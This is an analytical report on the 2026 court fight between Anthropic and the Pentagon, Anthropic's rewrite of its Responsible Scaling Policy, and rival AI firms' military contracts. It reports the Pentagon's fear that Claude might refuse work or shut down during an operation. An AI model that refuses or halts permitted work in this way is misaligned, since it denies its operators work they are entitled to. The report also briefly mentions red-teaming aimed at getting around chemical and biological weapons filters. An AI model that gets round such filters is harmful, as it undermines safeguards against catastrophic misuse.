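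This reasoning is weakest where it moves from Anthropic's contract to Claude's behaviour. The two bans existed only on paper, so refusing the "all lawful uses" clause changed nothing about what an installed copy of Claude would do. The majority relied instead on a prediction. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Katsas as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department thought it was entitled to. The prediction had some basis, since Anthropic had said that dropping the limits would betray its founding purpose. But it was a guess about future training, and the court deferred to the Pentagon on it.

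The two courts also differed on procedure. Lin faulted Hegseth for ignoring milder measures, but the majority accepted that he could prefer "a clean break" to a slow and uncertain inquiry into each contractor's use of Claude. It also held that the need for speed allowed the Pentagon to hear Anthropic's objections after excluding it. The Pentagon sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider. The majority reasoned that any failure to give earlier notice had not harmed the company, because it had by then made its case and lost.

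### Punishment for speech or for refusal

The sharpest disagreement between the courts concerns free speech. The First Amendment protects government contractors, as well as private citizens, from retaliation for what they say on public matters. A company that claims retaliation must show three things:

- it engaged in protected speech;
- the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking;
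- the speech was a substantial reason for the response.

The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same had the company kept quiet.

Courts give the government more leeway to penalize speech when it acts as an employer or a buyer. In those cases, they weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interest in running its operations well, a test from the Supreme Court's 1968 decision in *Pickering v. Board of Education*. Lin held that this test did not apply because the government had used powers that no ordinary customer has. It had shut Anthropic out of all federal work and told private companies not to deal with it. She added that Anthropic would win under the *Pickering* test too.

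Lin drew her evidence largely from the officials' own words. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memorandum listed the company's hostility in the press among the reasons the risk had grown. The Pentagon had bought Claude under the same two restrictions for two years without recording any security concern, and the private talks had stayed polite throughout, so Lin inferred that the publicity was what had changed.

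The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this partly because the government's lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of its contract. If so, she reasoned, accepting the clause would not have spared the company. This is one of her less convincing points, because Hegseth had told Anthropic on 24 February that it could avoid punishment by accepting, and Michael was still trying to close a deal on 4 March.

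The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy is protected speech but found that the speech did not cause the exclusion. It held that the Pentagon acted because the company would not accept a contract term that the department considered essential. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public statement and tied the threat to the clause, which supports the majority's view. But Amodei had been arguing his case publicly since January, so the threat also followed some of the speech.

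The refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but not why Trump extended the ban to agencies with no part in any war or why Hegseth told contractors to drop business unrelated to the military. Each court may therefore be right about the measures that only it reviewed. But they cannot both be entirely right, because Lin also found retaliation in the § 3252 designation, which Hegseth made at the same time as the § 4713 exclusion and largely for the same reasons.

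The majority's finding ties the penalty more closely to a safety commitment than Lin's does. If Katsas is right, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for keeping two usage restrictions, and a company that wants to avoid the same treatment has to give up its restrictions. If Lin is right, Anthropic's public argument provoked the punishment, and a rival might hope to keep its restrictions by saying less about them.

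### The dissent and the case for rehearing

Henderson was appointed by a Republican president, and Katsas and Rao by Trump. She thought the majority had read "manipulate" far too broadly. The word appears in the statute beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she took it to mean acts that are intentionally subversive and deceptive. If it covered every deliberate design choice, Congress would hardly have needed to mention sabotage, since sabotaging a product is already a way of manipulating it.

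There is also a practical reason to treat open and hidden restrictions differently. A buyer who knows what a product will not do can plan around the gap or choose another product, whereas a supply chain attack is dangerous because the buyer does not know about it. Bot Mutiny reports that Henderson concluded that Congress had not aimed the law at suppliers who are "honest and upfront" about enforcing unwelcome restrictions.

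Her reading also avoids making every developer of a large AI model a supply chain risk. They all train their models to refuse some requests, which is enough to meet the majority's definition, so only the secretary's decision to act separates Anthropic from the others. Henderson warned that the company's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk designation. The majority can answer that Congress meant to give him that discretion, and that he must still justify each exclusion to a court. But a court will rarely reject his justification if it accepts a prediction about future training and does not ask about motive.

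Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government filed its opposition on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

Besides the meaning of "manipulate", the lack of notice is a good reason for the full court to reconsider the case. The Pentagon claimed that it could not wait to hear from Anthropic, yet it allowed 180 days for removing Claude and required the company to keep supplying it in the meantime. Anthropic pointed to this contradiction in its first emergency motion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The later review was a weak substitute for an early hearing because the official who conducted it had already said publicly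 that his decision was final. The government's best reply is that the country was at war and that replacing Claude would take months, so the work had to start immediately. That is a good reason to start looking for a substitute, but it does not explain why the Pentagon could not have given Anthropic a week to respond before issuing a formal finding against it.

### What is in force

When Morse wrote on 20 November, the full court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, so the § 4713 exclusion remained in force. It keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for the department, but ETV Bharat notes that it does not bar Anthropic from the federal government as a whole.

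Lin's judgment covers the other measures. She vacated (cancelled) the § 3252 designation, according to Lee, Ramsden and Baptista's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). She also refused the government's request to delay her permanent injunction by a week. Her ruling was still in effect on the day of the D.C. Circuit's decision, according to the news report *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, published by Formosa Deportiva.

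| Measure | Who ruled on it | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Lin | Agencies may not carry it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' business with Anthropic | Lin | Unlawful |
| § 3252 designation | Lin | Cancelled |
| § 4713 exclusion | D.C. Circuit | In force, with a rehearing request pending |

Anthropic's victory in California changed little for the military. The designation that Lin cancelled overlapped with the one that survived, and Bot Mutiny cites a report in *Wired* that both rulings could face years of appeals. The victory matters more to Anthropic's other customers, because a defence contractor can again use Claude for commercial work and a civilian agency can buy it.

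### Who should set the limits

The judges were interpreting procurement laws, but they also took positions on who should decide how a democracy uses AI in war. The majority ends its opinion by addressing this question, warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation and that an unconstrained one might pick the wrong targets. It leaves the president and the secretary to balance these dangers.

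The argument for this view is about accountability. Voters can remove a president who allows a reckless use of AI, and Congress can forbid the use by law, but neither can remove the head of a private company. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so if each sets its own conditions, the military's options depend on the opinions of a few executives, who may change their minds or sell the business. People who admire Anthropic's two restrictions might still object if a supplier refused to let its model help defend a particular ally.

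But the argument shows only that officials should decide what the military does, not that a given company must help. Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's authority over military decisions and offered to help with the move to another supplier. According to an analysis on Lawfare, a website about national security law, ordinary procurement rules would have allowed the government to end its contracts, decline to renew them, or tell its main contractors not to use Anthropic on specific projects. In an extreme case, it could have sought to debar the company, a formal exclusion with its own procedures.

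Accountability is also a reason to limit the secretary's power. Congress is elected too, and it decided when he may exclude a supplier, so a judge who holds him to the statute is enforcing a democratic choice. The government's claim to authority also depends on public scrutiny, which is weaker if the government can punish critics by ending their contracts. Voters need to hear from people who understand the technology, and in California, 38 employees of major AI companies told Lin that the government's measures would discourage debate among those best placed to foresee misuse. When she asked the government's lawyer whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, he would not answer yes or no.

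The Pentagon has a reasonable objection to relying on ordinary cancellation, because it also gets Claude through other companies' software, and ending its own contract with Anthropic would not have removed the model. An earlier Lawfare analysis, though critical of the designation, agreed that Claude raised real concerns about the supplier's reliability. Lin thought the normal rules on subcontractors could deal with this. The majority, which worried about having to check every contractor's use of Claude, was more realistic about the size of the task.

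Even so, the Pentagon could have solved that problem without declaring Anthropic a danger to national security. Hegseth's January memorandum had already told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and the department could have asked its contractors to meet the same condition in the tools they use for military work. Anthropic would have lost those sales because of its terms, which is the normal consequence of refusing a customer. The designation added a stigma that frightened businesses with no military work. Lin observed that a public example works by deterring others, and that the likely audience was other AI companies and defence contractors.

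### What the next company faces

An official could learn from both rulings how to press another AI developer lawfully. He could make "all lawful uses" a condition of sale and stop buying from any company that declined. He could then use § 4713 to exclude the company from the Pentagon's supply chain, including contractors' military work, without claiming that the company meant any harm. If he could show some urgency, he could exclude the company before hearing its objections. He would be wise to give the company's refusal as his only reason and to avoid insulting it on social media.

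At least while Lin's judgment stands, the same official could not use § 3252 against a company that had been open about its restrictions, and he could not order contractors to end their unrelated business with it. Neither court decided whether the Pentagon could use the Defense Production Act to force a company to supply a model without its restrictions, because Hegseth threatened this but never tried it.

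The rulings also differ in how far they bind other judges. The D.C. Circuit's decision binds later panels of the only court that can review § 4713 exclusions, unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it. Lin is a single trial judge, and other judges may follow or ignore her decision. A company that refuses the Pentagon today therefore has firmer protection for its civilian business than for its military business, and it would have to go to court to protect either. Anthropic could afford two lawsuits and withstand months of uncertainty. A smaller developer that sold mainly to defence contractors might give up its restrictions before a judge had considered its case.

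## Did Pentagon pressure lead Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause?

On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which dropped the company's best-known promise, the pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Despite the timing, the change does not appear to have been a concession to the Pentagon. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to lift its limits on military use of Claude, and the pause pledge was a separate limit on Anthropic's own conduct. Work on the rewrite had also begun well before the dispute.

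### What the old pledge required

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, was the last to contain the pledge. The policy called the pledge "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Each capability threshold required a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If Anthropic could not show that a model was below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

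If the safeguards for a released model were not ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those failed, it had to withdraw the model. If it could not protect a model from theft, it had to delete the weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Anthropic also wrote that "we will pause training" if a model in training was at least as capable as one that needed the stronger security standard, and the pause would last until that standard was in place.

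These detailed rules covered only ASL-3, the safeguards in place since May 2025. The next level, ASL-4, would apply to models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic had promised to specify the safeguards for each threshold before training or releasing a model that reached it, but by February 2026 it had not done so for ASL-4. The pledge therefore mattered mainly for a future pause under ASL-4.

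The pledge also had an escape clause in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its protections if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and make the case for regulation to the US government. Williams and Freund trace the clause back to the first version of the RSP, which allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version, in October 2024.

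Anthropic had loosened other parts of the policy too. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it decided that the ASL-3 security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The company gave technical reasons for each change, and all of the changes came before the Pentagon first demanded "all lawful uses" in September 2025.

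### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix keeps a duty to delay, but only for "highly capable" models. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

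The duty applies in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead". In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own precautions are as good.

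Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, so the new policy requires no delay in that case, even though Anthropic considers such a race likely enough to prepare for. The company also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Uncertainty about rivals is now enough to lift the duty to delay, whereas under the old policy uncertainty about a model's abilities was a reason to add safeguards.

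| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to pause or delay | Safeguards lag behind the model's abilities | A highly capable model, plus either a significant lead or equally careful rivals |
| Unclear test results | Anthropic must treat the threshold as crossed | Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed it |
| Models that could replace a junior AI researcher | ASL-3 security and a written case that the risks are acceptable | No separate threshold |
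| Protection against theft by states | A duty at the next safety level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Notice to the US government | A duty when a model needs more than basic safeguards | No such duty in the policy |

Anthropic still promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. Williams and Freund point out that the text leaves unclear whether the company would pause if it could not meet even the commitments that don't depend on its rivals.

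### What Anthropic added

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety goals. For instance, the company plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats or suspicious behaviour by staff and models. It also plans to publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder", a set of laws that would become stricter as risks grow. If Anthropic misses a goal, it has to say so but does not have to stop building models.

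Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed one of these goals in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to build a method of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. So a public goal can produce useful work without the threat of a pause. But Anthropic judged its own success, and it had chosen a goal it already had "moderate confidence" of reaching.

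The new Risk Reports also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if they could pose significant extra risks. If the company decides that the danger from the industry is high but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to it, it must compare its precautions with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. When the policy requires an outside review, the reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, sees an almost complete report, and publishes its findings.

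These additions help outsiders see a danger, but they do not require the company to act on it. Williams and Freund worry that if the company admitted to an unacceptable risk in a report and still defended releasing the model, it would face less of a reaction than if it broke a pledge to pause.

### Revisions since February

Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* at least four times since then without restoring the pledge. In the latest known version, 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the appendix does not cover. This describes the company's attitude but does not oblige it to pause. Anthropic first added language to this effect on 2 April, in an update it described as mostly clarification.

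Other revisions were more substantial. In late April, Anthropic made oversight stricter by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. In July, it began requiring that every redaction in a Risk Report be publicly noted, but it also stopped promising fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees now receive them.

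The July version also explains that a model does not cross the automated research threshold if AI tools merely offset a slowdown in progress from other causes. The duty to delay depends on that threshold, so this reading makes the duty harder to trigger.

Anthropic can still pause without a pledge. In November 2026 it held back the general release of new advanced models and delayed its next training run by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That month, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Under version 3.0, a pause depends in most situations on Anthropic being willing to do so.

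### The reasons Anthropic gave

In its February announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy, one of which was that its test results were unclear. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but such uncertain evidence was unlikely to persuade them.

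Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate". It wrote that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that federal discussion of safety had made little progress.

The remaining reason was that one company might be unable to meet the higher standards alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged its own top security standard "currently not possible". That standard is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and RAND thought reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 so that it was easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

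Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. He says he began pushing for the new version in February 2025, a year before it appeared, and wished it had come sooner. He also says its main purpose was to fix flaws in the policy's design, and that neither a sudden rise in risk nor a recent loss of hope in regulation prompted it.

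Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked well when its demands were ambitious but achievable. To meet ASL-3, many departments had to cooperate on filters to block requests for help with biological weapons, and he doubts they would have done so without that requirement. But Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds, for ASL-4, within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to secure the models against state hackers by then without stopping development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much.

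The pledge to pause gave Anthropic a strong reason to conclude that its models were not dangerous, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced it to stop. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions. His account is persuasive because it is embarrassing for Anthropic. But the company could also have reduced the conflict of interest by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations yet do the related work of reviewing Risk Reports, which makes that solution difficult but not impossible.

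### Was it a broken promise?

Many of the company's critics thought so. One person who replied to Karnofsky took it for granted that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and was sadder that Karnofsky seemed to avoid responsibility for the lack of regulation. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the pledge was binding. The company's relations with the AI safety community had not recovered by November, when *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described mounting criticism from people Anthropic had once counted as its closest allies, over the RSP and other issues.

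Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if rivals were less careful. He accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that the policy was binding. He also argues that a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve little, because some rivals would see it as an opportunity and the public might see it as alarmism. He thinks such a pause could be right in some future situation, but doubts that anyone can define that situation well enough to promise a pause in advance.

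Williams and Freund were critical of Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge at first but later viewed it more favourably. They reason that Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and later used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. Using the clause would have tempted the company to claim that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot. They prefer an honest withdrawal to a promise the company was unlikely to keep.

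The old text supports the critics on one point, because "we will pause training" is an explicit promise, though defenders of the change call it "implied". Anthropic also did not invoke the escape clause. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". By rewriting the policy early, it avoided the public admission of danger that the clause would have required. Karnofsky replies that dropping the pledge at the last moment would have sent a worse message, that companies abandon such promises as soon as they become inconvenient.

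It is more accurate to say that Anthropic withdrew its promise than that it broke it. The company is not known to have trained a model that the old text prohibited, and the policy allowed the board to change that text. But a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt its business, and Anthropic withdrew this one because it expected pausing to do so.

### Did the Pentagon cause the change?

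No known document shows the Pentagon asking Anthropic to drop the pledge. Pentagon officials may have had a reason to dislike the old policy, because it could have required Anthropic to withdraw a model that the military was using. But accepting the "all lawful uses" clause would not have changed when Anthropic had to pause. Officials also had little reason to want another change in the rewritten policy, which removed Anthropic's duty to tell the US government when a model needed stronger protection.

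The timing is the best evidence that Pentagon pressure played a part, but it is weak evidence. Anthropic published the rewrite five months after the Pentagon's first demand and on the same day as the ultimatum. But Karnofsky had started pushing for it seven months before the negotiations began. Anthropic dates the red-teaming goal in its Roadmap to 19 February, five days before Hegseth met Amodei, so at least some of the changes were ready by then. The Pentagon might still have affected the final wording or the publication date, but no public evidence shows that it did.

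Anthropic's behaviour that week also counts against the idea that Pentagon pressure led it to drop the pledge. Amodei publicly refused Hegseth's demand two days after the company published its new policy. Accepting the demand would have been a better way to placate the Pentagon. Anthropic might have hoped that a looser safety policy would make it look more cooperative and help it keep its two bans, but there is no sign that it offered the change to the Pentagon as a concession.

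Anthropic then had several chances to restore the pledge. By April it had lost its Pentagon agreement and won an injunction in California, and it was revising the policy anyway. If the company had dropped the pledge only to please the Pentagon, it had much less reason to leave the pledge out after that. This evidence is not conclusive, because Anthropic still wanted to work with the government and reinstating the pledge would have been awkward.

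Pentagon pressure probably did not cause Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause. Anthropic had reasons for the change that predate the dispute, and the evidence of pressure is much weaker for the pledge than for the usage restrictions.

### Did federal inaction contribute?

It is more plausible that Washington's failure to regulate weakened the pledge. Anthropic designed the RSP on the assumption that governments would eventually join in. It hoped that by the time models reached the higher thresholds, the dangers would be clear and governments would help with safeguards that one company could not manage alone. The 2024 escape clause already mentioned lobbying the US government, so the company did not invent this explanation in 2026.

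Under the new policy, regulation could bring back a duty to delay. Anthropic promises to match its competitors if all of them have contained the risk, and a law binding every developer could create that situation. The laws that existed by February 2026 did much less. Anthropic describes the rules in California, New York and the EU as requiring developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Karnofsky says no government had come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause.

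There are good reasons to treat this explanation with caution. Companies have an interest in blaming governments for their own decisions. No federal law required such safeguards when Anthropic made the pledge in 2023 either, so the difference was that Anthropic no longer expected one. Karnofsky says he had stopped expecting sufficient regulation some time before the rewrite, which suggests that government inaction made the pledge harder to keep but did not determine when Anthropic dropped it. Williams and Freund add that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

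Inaction is also different from pressure, because the lack of a law could make the old RSP harder to keep even if nobody in Washington wanted a weaker one. The Pentagon may have indirectly made it harder still, since Anthropic thought the strongest security would need help from national security agencies and was in open conflict with the Pentagon, the largest of them. But the company did not give this conflict as a reason for the change.

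### Did competition contribute?

Of the possible reasons for the change, competition has the most support in the policy itself. Anthropic justifies the rewrite as a response to a "collective action problem", in which a company that pauses alone lets "the developers with the weakest protections" set the pace. It still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on what its rivals are doing. Every earlier version of the RSP had allowed some exception because of rivals, but version 3.0 moved this concern from a footnote to the centre of the policy.

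Anthropic says it worries about rivals because a company that falls behind can no longer do safety research at the frontier or influence the industry. Such a company would also lose customers and revenue, which the policy does not mention. Karnofsky acknowledges more directly that declaring a model over the next threshold could have been extremely damaging to the company. Anthropic had both safety and commercial reasons for its decision, so the decision alone cannot show which mattered more.

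The design flaws Karnofsky describes also depend largely on competition. Anthropic was under pressure to find its models safe because a pause would have hurt it badly, mainly because rivals would have continued. Even the technical difficulty of stopping state hackers would matter less to a developer with no competitors, because it could wait until the problem was solved.

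## How did other AI companies answer the Pentagon?

No other company is known to have refused the Pentagon as Anthropic did. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI all agreed to let the military use their models for any lawful purpose, and by 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had deals with eight companies for its classified networks. OpenAI has published part of its contract, so outsiders can check how far its limits go beyond existing law. The other companies' terms are almost entirely secret.

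### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. It had not supplied models for classified work before, and says this was because its safeguards were not ready. OpenAI published extracts from the contract the next day. Its three "red lines" rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for making high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring.

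OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes", essentially the term Anthropic had refused, and then lists limits. OpenAI also required that the models run only in the cloud, inside a "safety stack" of filters and monitoring software that it controls, and that OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside the government. OpenAI claimed that this gave the agreement more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It also told the government that it opposed designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, and asked officials to offer every AI developer the same terms.

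Many people criticised the wording as vague, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went back to the Pentagon to seek additional wording. On 2 March OpenAI published an addition that bars intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The addition records the Pentagon's understanding that the ban covers tracking people with commercially purchased personal data. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

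### Do OpenAI's limits go beyond the law?

The limit on weapons stops the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth on 6 July that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive does require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department wrote that directive and can rewrite it, and Warren asked Hegseth whether he planned to.

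OpenAI says a change of policy would not matter, because the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing but not in the sentence about human control. It identifies the surveillance laws by the years Congress passed them, 1947 and 1978, but Congress has amended both many times since, so the years don't show which version applies. An unpublished part of the contract may clarify this.

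The limit on high-stakes decisions has the same weakness. OpenAI's red line rules out automating them, but the contract prohibits it only where existing rules already require a human's approval.

The March addition made a real difference on surveillance. The February text barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and tied even that ban to existing law. Warren noted that the Pentagon regularly acquires large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data, and complained that a lawful-use standard leaves room for abusing them. If the Pentagon is barred from using such data to track Americans, it has given up something the law probably allows. Amodei had worried about the same gap in the law.

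The government could still interpret the new wording narrowly. It covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so officials could argue that it does not apply to information about Americans that they collect while looking for someone else. It also begins with "consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer might read as limiting the ban to what is already illegal. That reading is difficult to defend because it would make the explicit mention of purchased data almost redundant.

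OpenAI's firmest limit on weapons may be technical. It will not install its models on "edge" devices, meaning hardware in the field such as a drone, and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This argument is convincing for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio link, but less so for a weapon that stays connected and could take instructions from a model in a data centre.

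### Who judges a breach, and what can OpenAI do about it?

Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude. OpenAI says its cloud service lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by using classifiers, which are programs that detect particular kinds of request. If OpenAI's arrangement works as described, it is a clear improvement on Anthropic's.

Spotting a suspicious request is easier than establishing that it breaks the contract. The published extracts do not specify who decides. Most of the limits depend on what the law requires, and OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) leaves authorised agencies and oversight bodies to judge whether government conduct is lawful. So if OpenAI's engineers saw what they believed was illegal surveillance and the Pentagon's lawyers disagreed, OpenAI would not, by its own account,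 have the final word. The company has promised $5 million in training, technical support and product credits to help public oversight bodies do this work.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government violated it, "as with any contract", but does not expect to need to. It names no other remedy. Termination would lose OpenAI the business without undoing any surveillance that had already happened. Leaving might also be difficult, since the government insisted that Anthropic keep serving the Pentagon during the phase-out.

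OpenAI replies that it does not rely on the contract alone. It controls the safety stack and has staff involved, so it expects to prevent a prohibited use rather than respond to one. This is a good answer if the Pentagon has agreed that OpenAI may block requests that officials consider lawful. The extracts leave that unclear because they make the Pentagon's use subject to both "well-established safety and oversight protocols" and "operational requirements", without stating which takes priority.

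If OpenAI can block such requests, the Pentagon has given it more control over a working system than Anthropic had. That would be hard to reconcile with excluding Anthropic for fear of interference, since OpenAI can update its classifiers while the military is using the service. If OpenAI cannot block them, its critics are right that its only option is to leave.

The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's surveillance addition on or before 2 March, the day Michael wrote his memorandum describing Anthropic as a risk, so it was willing to put some limits on surveillance in writing. It may have accepted OpenAI's ban because OpenAI presented it as spelling out what "lawful" already meant, whereas Anthropic wanted a limit that would hold whatever the law allowed. OpenAI says the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal. Alternatively, the Pentagon may have been more willing to compromise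 with a company it was not fighting in public. Warren asked Hegseth whether he had offered any of the eight companies narrower terms that he had not offered Anthropic, and the answer would help distinguish between these explanations.

### The principles of 8 July

OpenAI set out its position more fully in July in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), which covers its existing Pentagon work and future partnerships. OpenAI says it consulted David Kris, an outside national security expert, and held listening sessions with its staff. The document repeats the three restrictions from February and describes them as consistent with the new principles.

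OpenAI's principles appear weaker on autonomous weapons than its February red line, which banned outright the use of its technology to direct them. The principles prohibit systems that select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters", but they say appropriate human judgment does not require a human decision on every action. People must decide what type of target a system may attack, where, for how long and under what constraints. The principles therefore seem to permit a weapon that picks individual targets within those bounds, after "heightened scrutiny".

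This relaxes OpenAI's original red line by making an unconditional promise conditional. It changes the contract less, because the contract's weapons clause was already conditional. The principles also allow offensive military operations, although OpenAI's general usage policies forbid customers from using its services to develop or use weapons. No known document shows that the Pentagon asked for the July wording. OpenAI attributes its "evolution" to changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and the threats countries face.

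The principles are stricter on surveillance in some ways. OpenAI will not support using AI within a country to infer sensitive traits about identifiable people and then disadvantage them, to punish people for exercising their rights, or to fabricate evidence. A government could not escape these limits by changing the law. But the ban on mass collection covers only what is "unauthorized or unconstrained", so a large surveillance programme with legal approval and some restrictions might be acceptable.

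The principles bind OpenAI rather than the government. If a partner's conduct persistently conflicts with them, OpenAI may "narrow, suspend, or end" the partnership. Nothing published shows that the Pentagon has accepted the milder options, narrowing and suspension, as contractual rights. OpenAI expects its decisions on particular projects to build up "case law", which it will share within the company. Outsiders will not be able to tell from the principles alone how strictly OpenAI applies them.

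OpenAI agrees with much of the Pentagon's argument about democratic authority. It believes that accountable institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI. But it wants those institutions to set limits, and supports legislation on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk military uses. Until Congress passes such laws, a contract that mostly refers to existing law will have the same gaps that OpenAI wants Congress to fill.

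### Google, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

xAI, which makes the Grok models, was the first of OpenAI's rivals known to have filled the gap. Warren's letter cites a news report of 23 February, the day before Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, that xAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use Grok in classified systems. Google followed before May. Curry (2026), in *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*, reported that xAI, Google and OpenAI had all accepted "any lawful use".

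On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with those three companies and with Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the chipmaker Nvidia and Reflection, a start-up that had not yet released a model. SpaceX signed for xAI, which it now owns. The Pentagon added the software company Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Two months later, Warren complained that Congress had learned nothing about the terms except that they allowed "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text of all eight agreements and any differences between them.

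Curry reported that Microsoft and Amazon are mainly providing computing infrastructure. But Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models, and it said in 2024 that it would apply its own usage policies to them. If it still does, the Pentagon could avoid some of OpenAI's restrictions by buying through Microsoft.

Google dropped its limits before the dispute began. In 2018, after staff protested against its work on Project Maven, the company published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It removed both pledges in February 2025. In a blog post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together. The new principles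 promise human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but they do not list forbidden uses.

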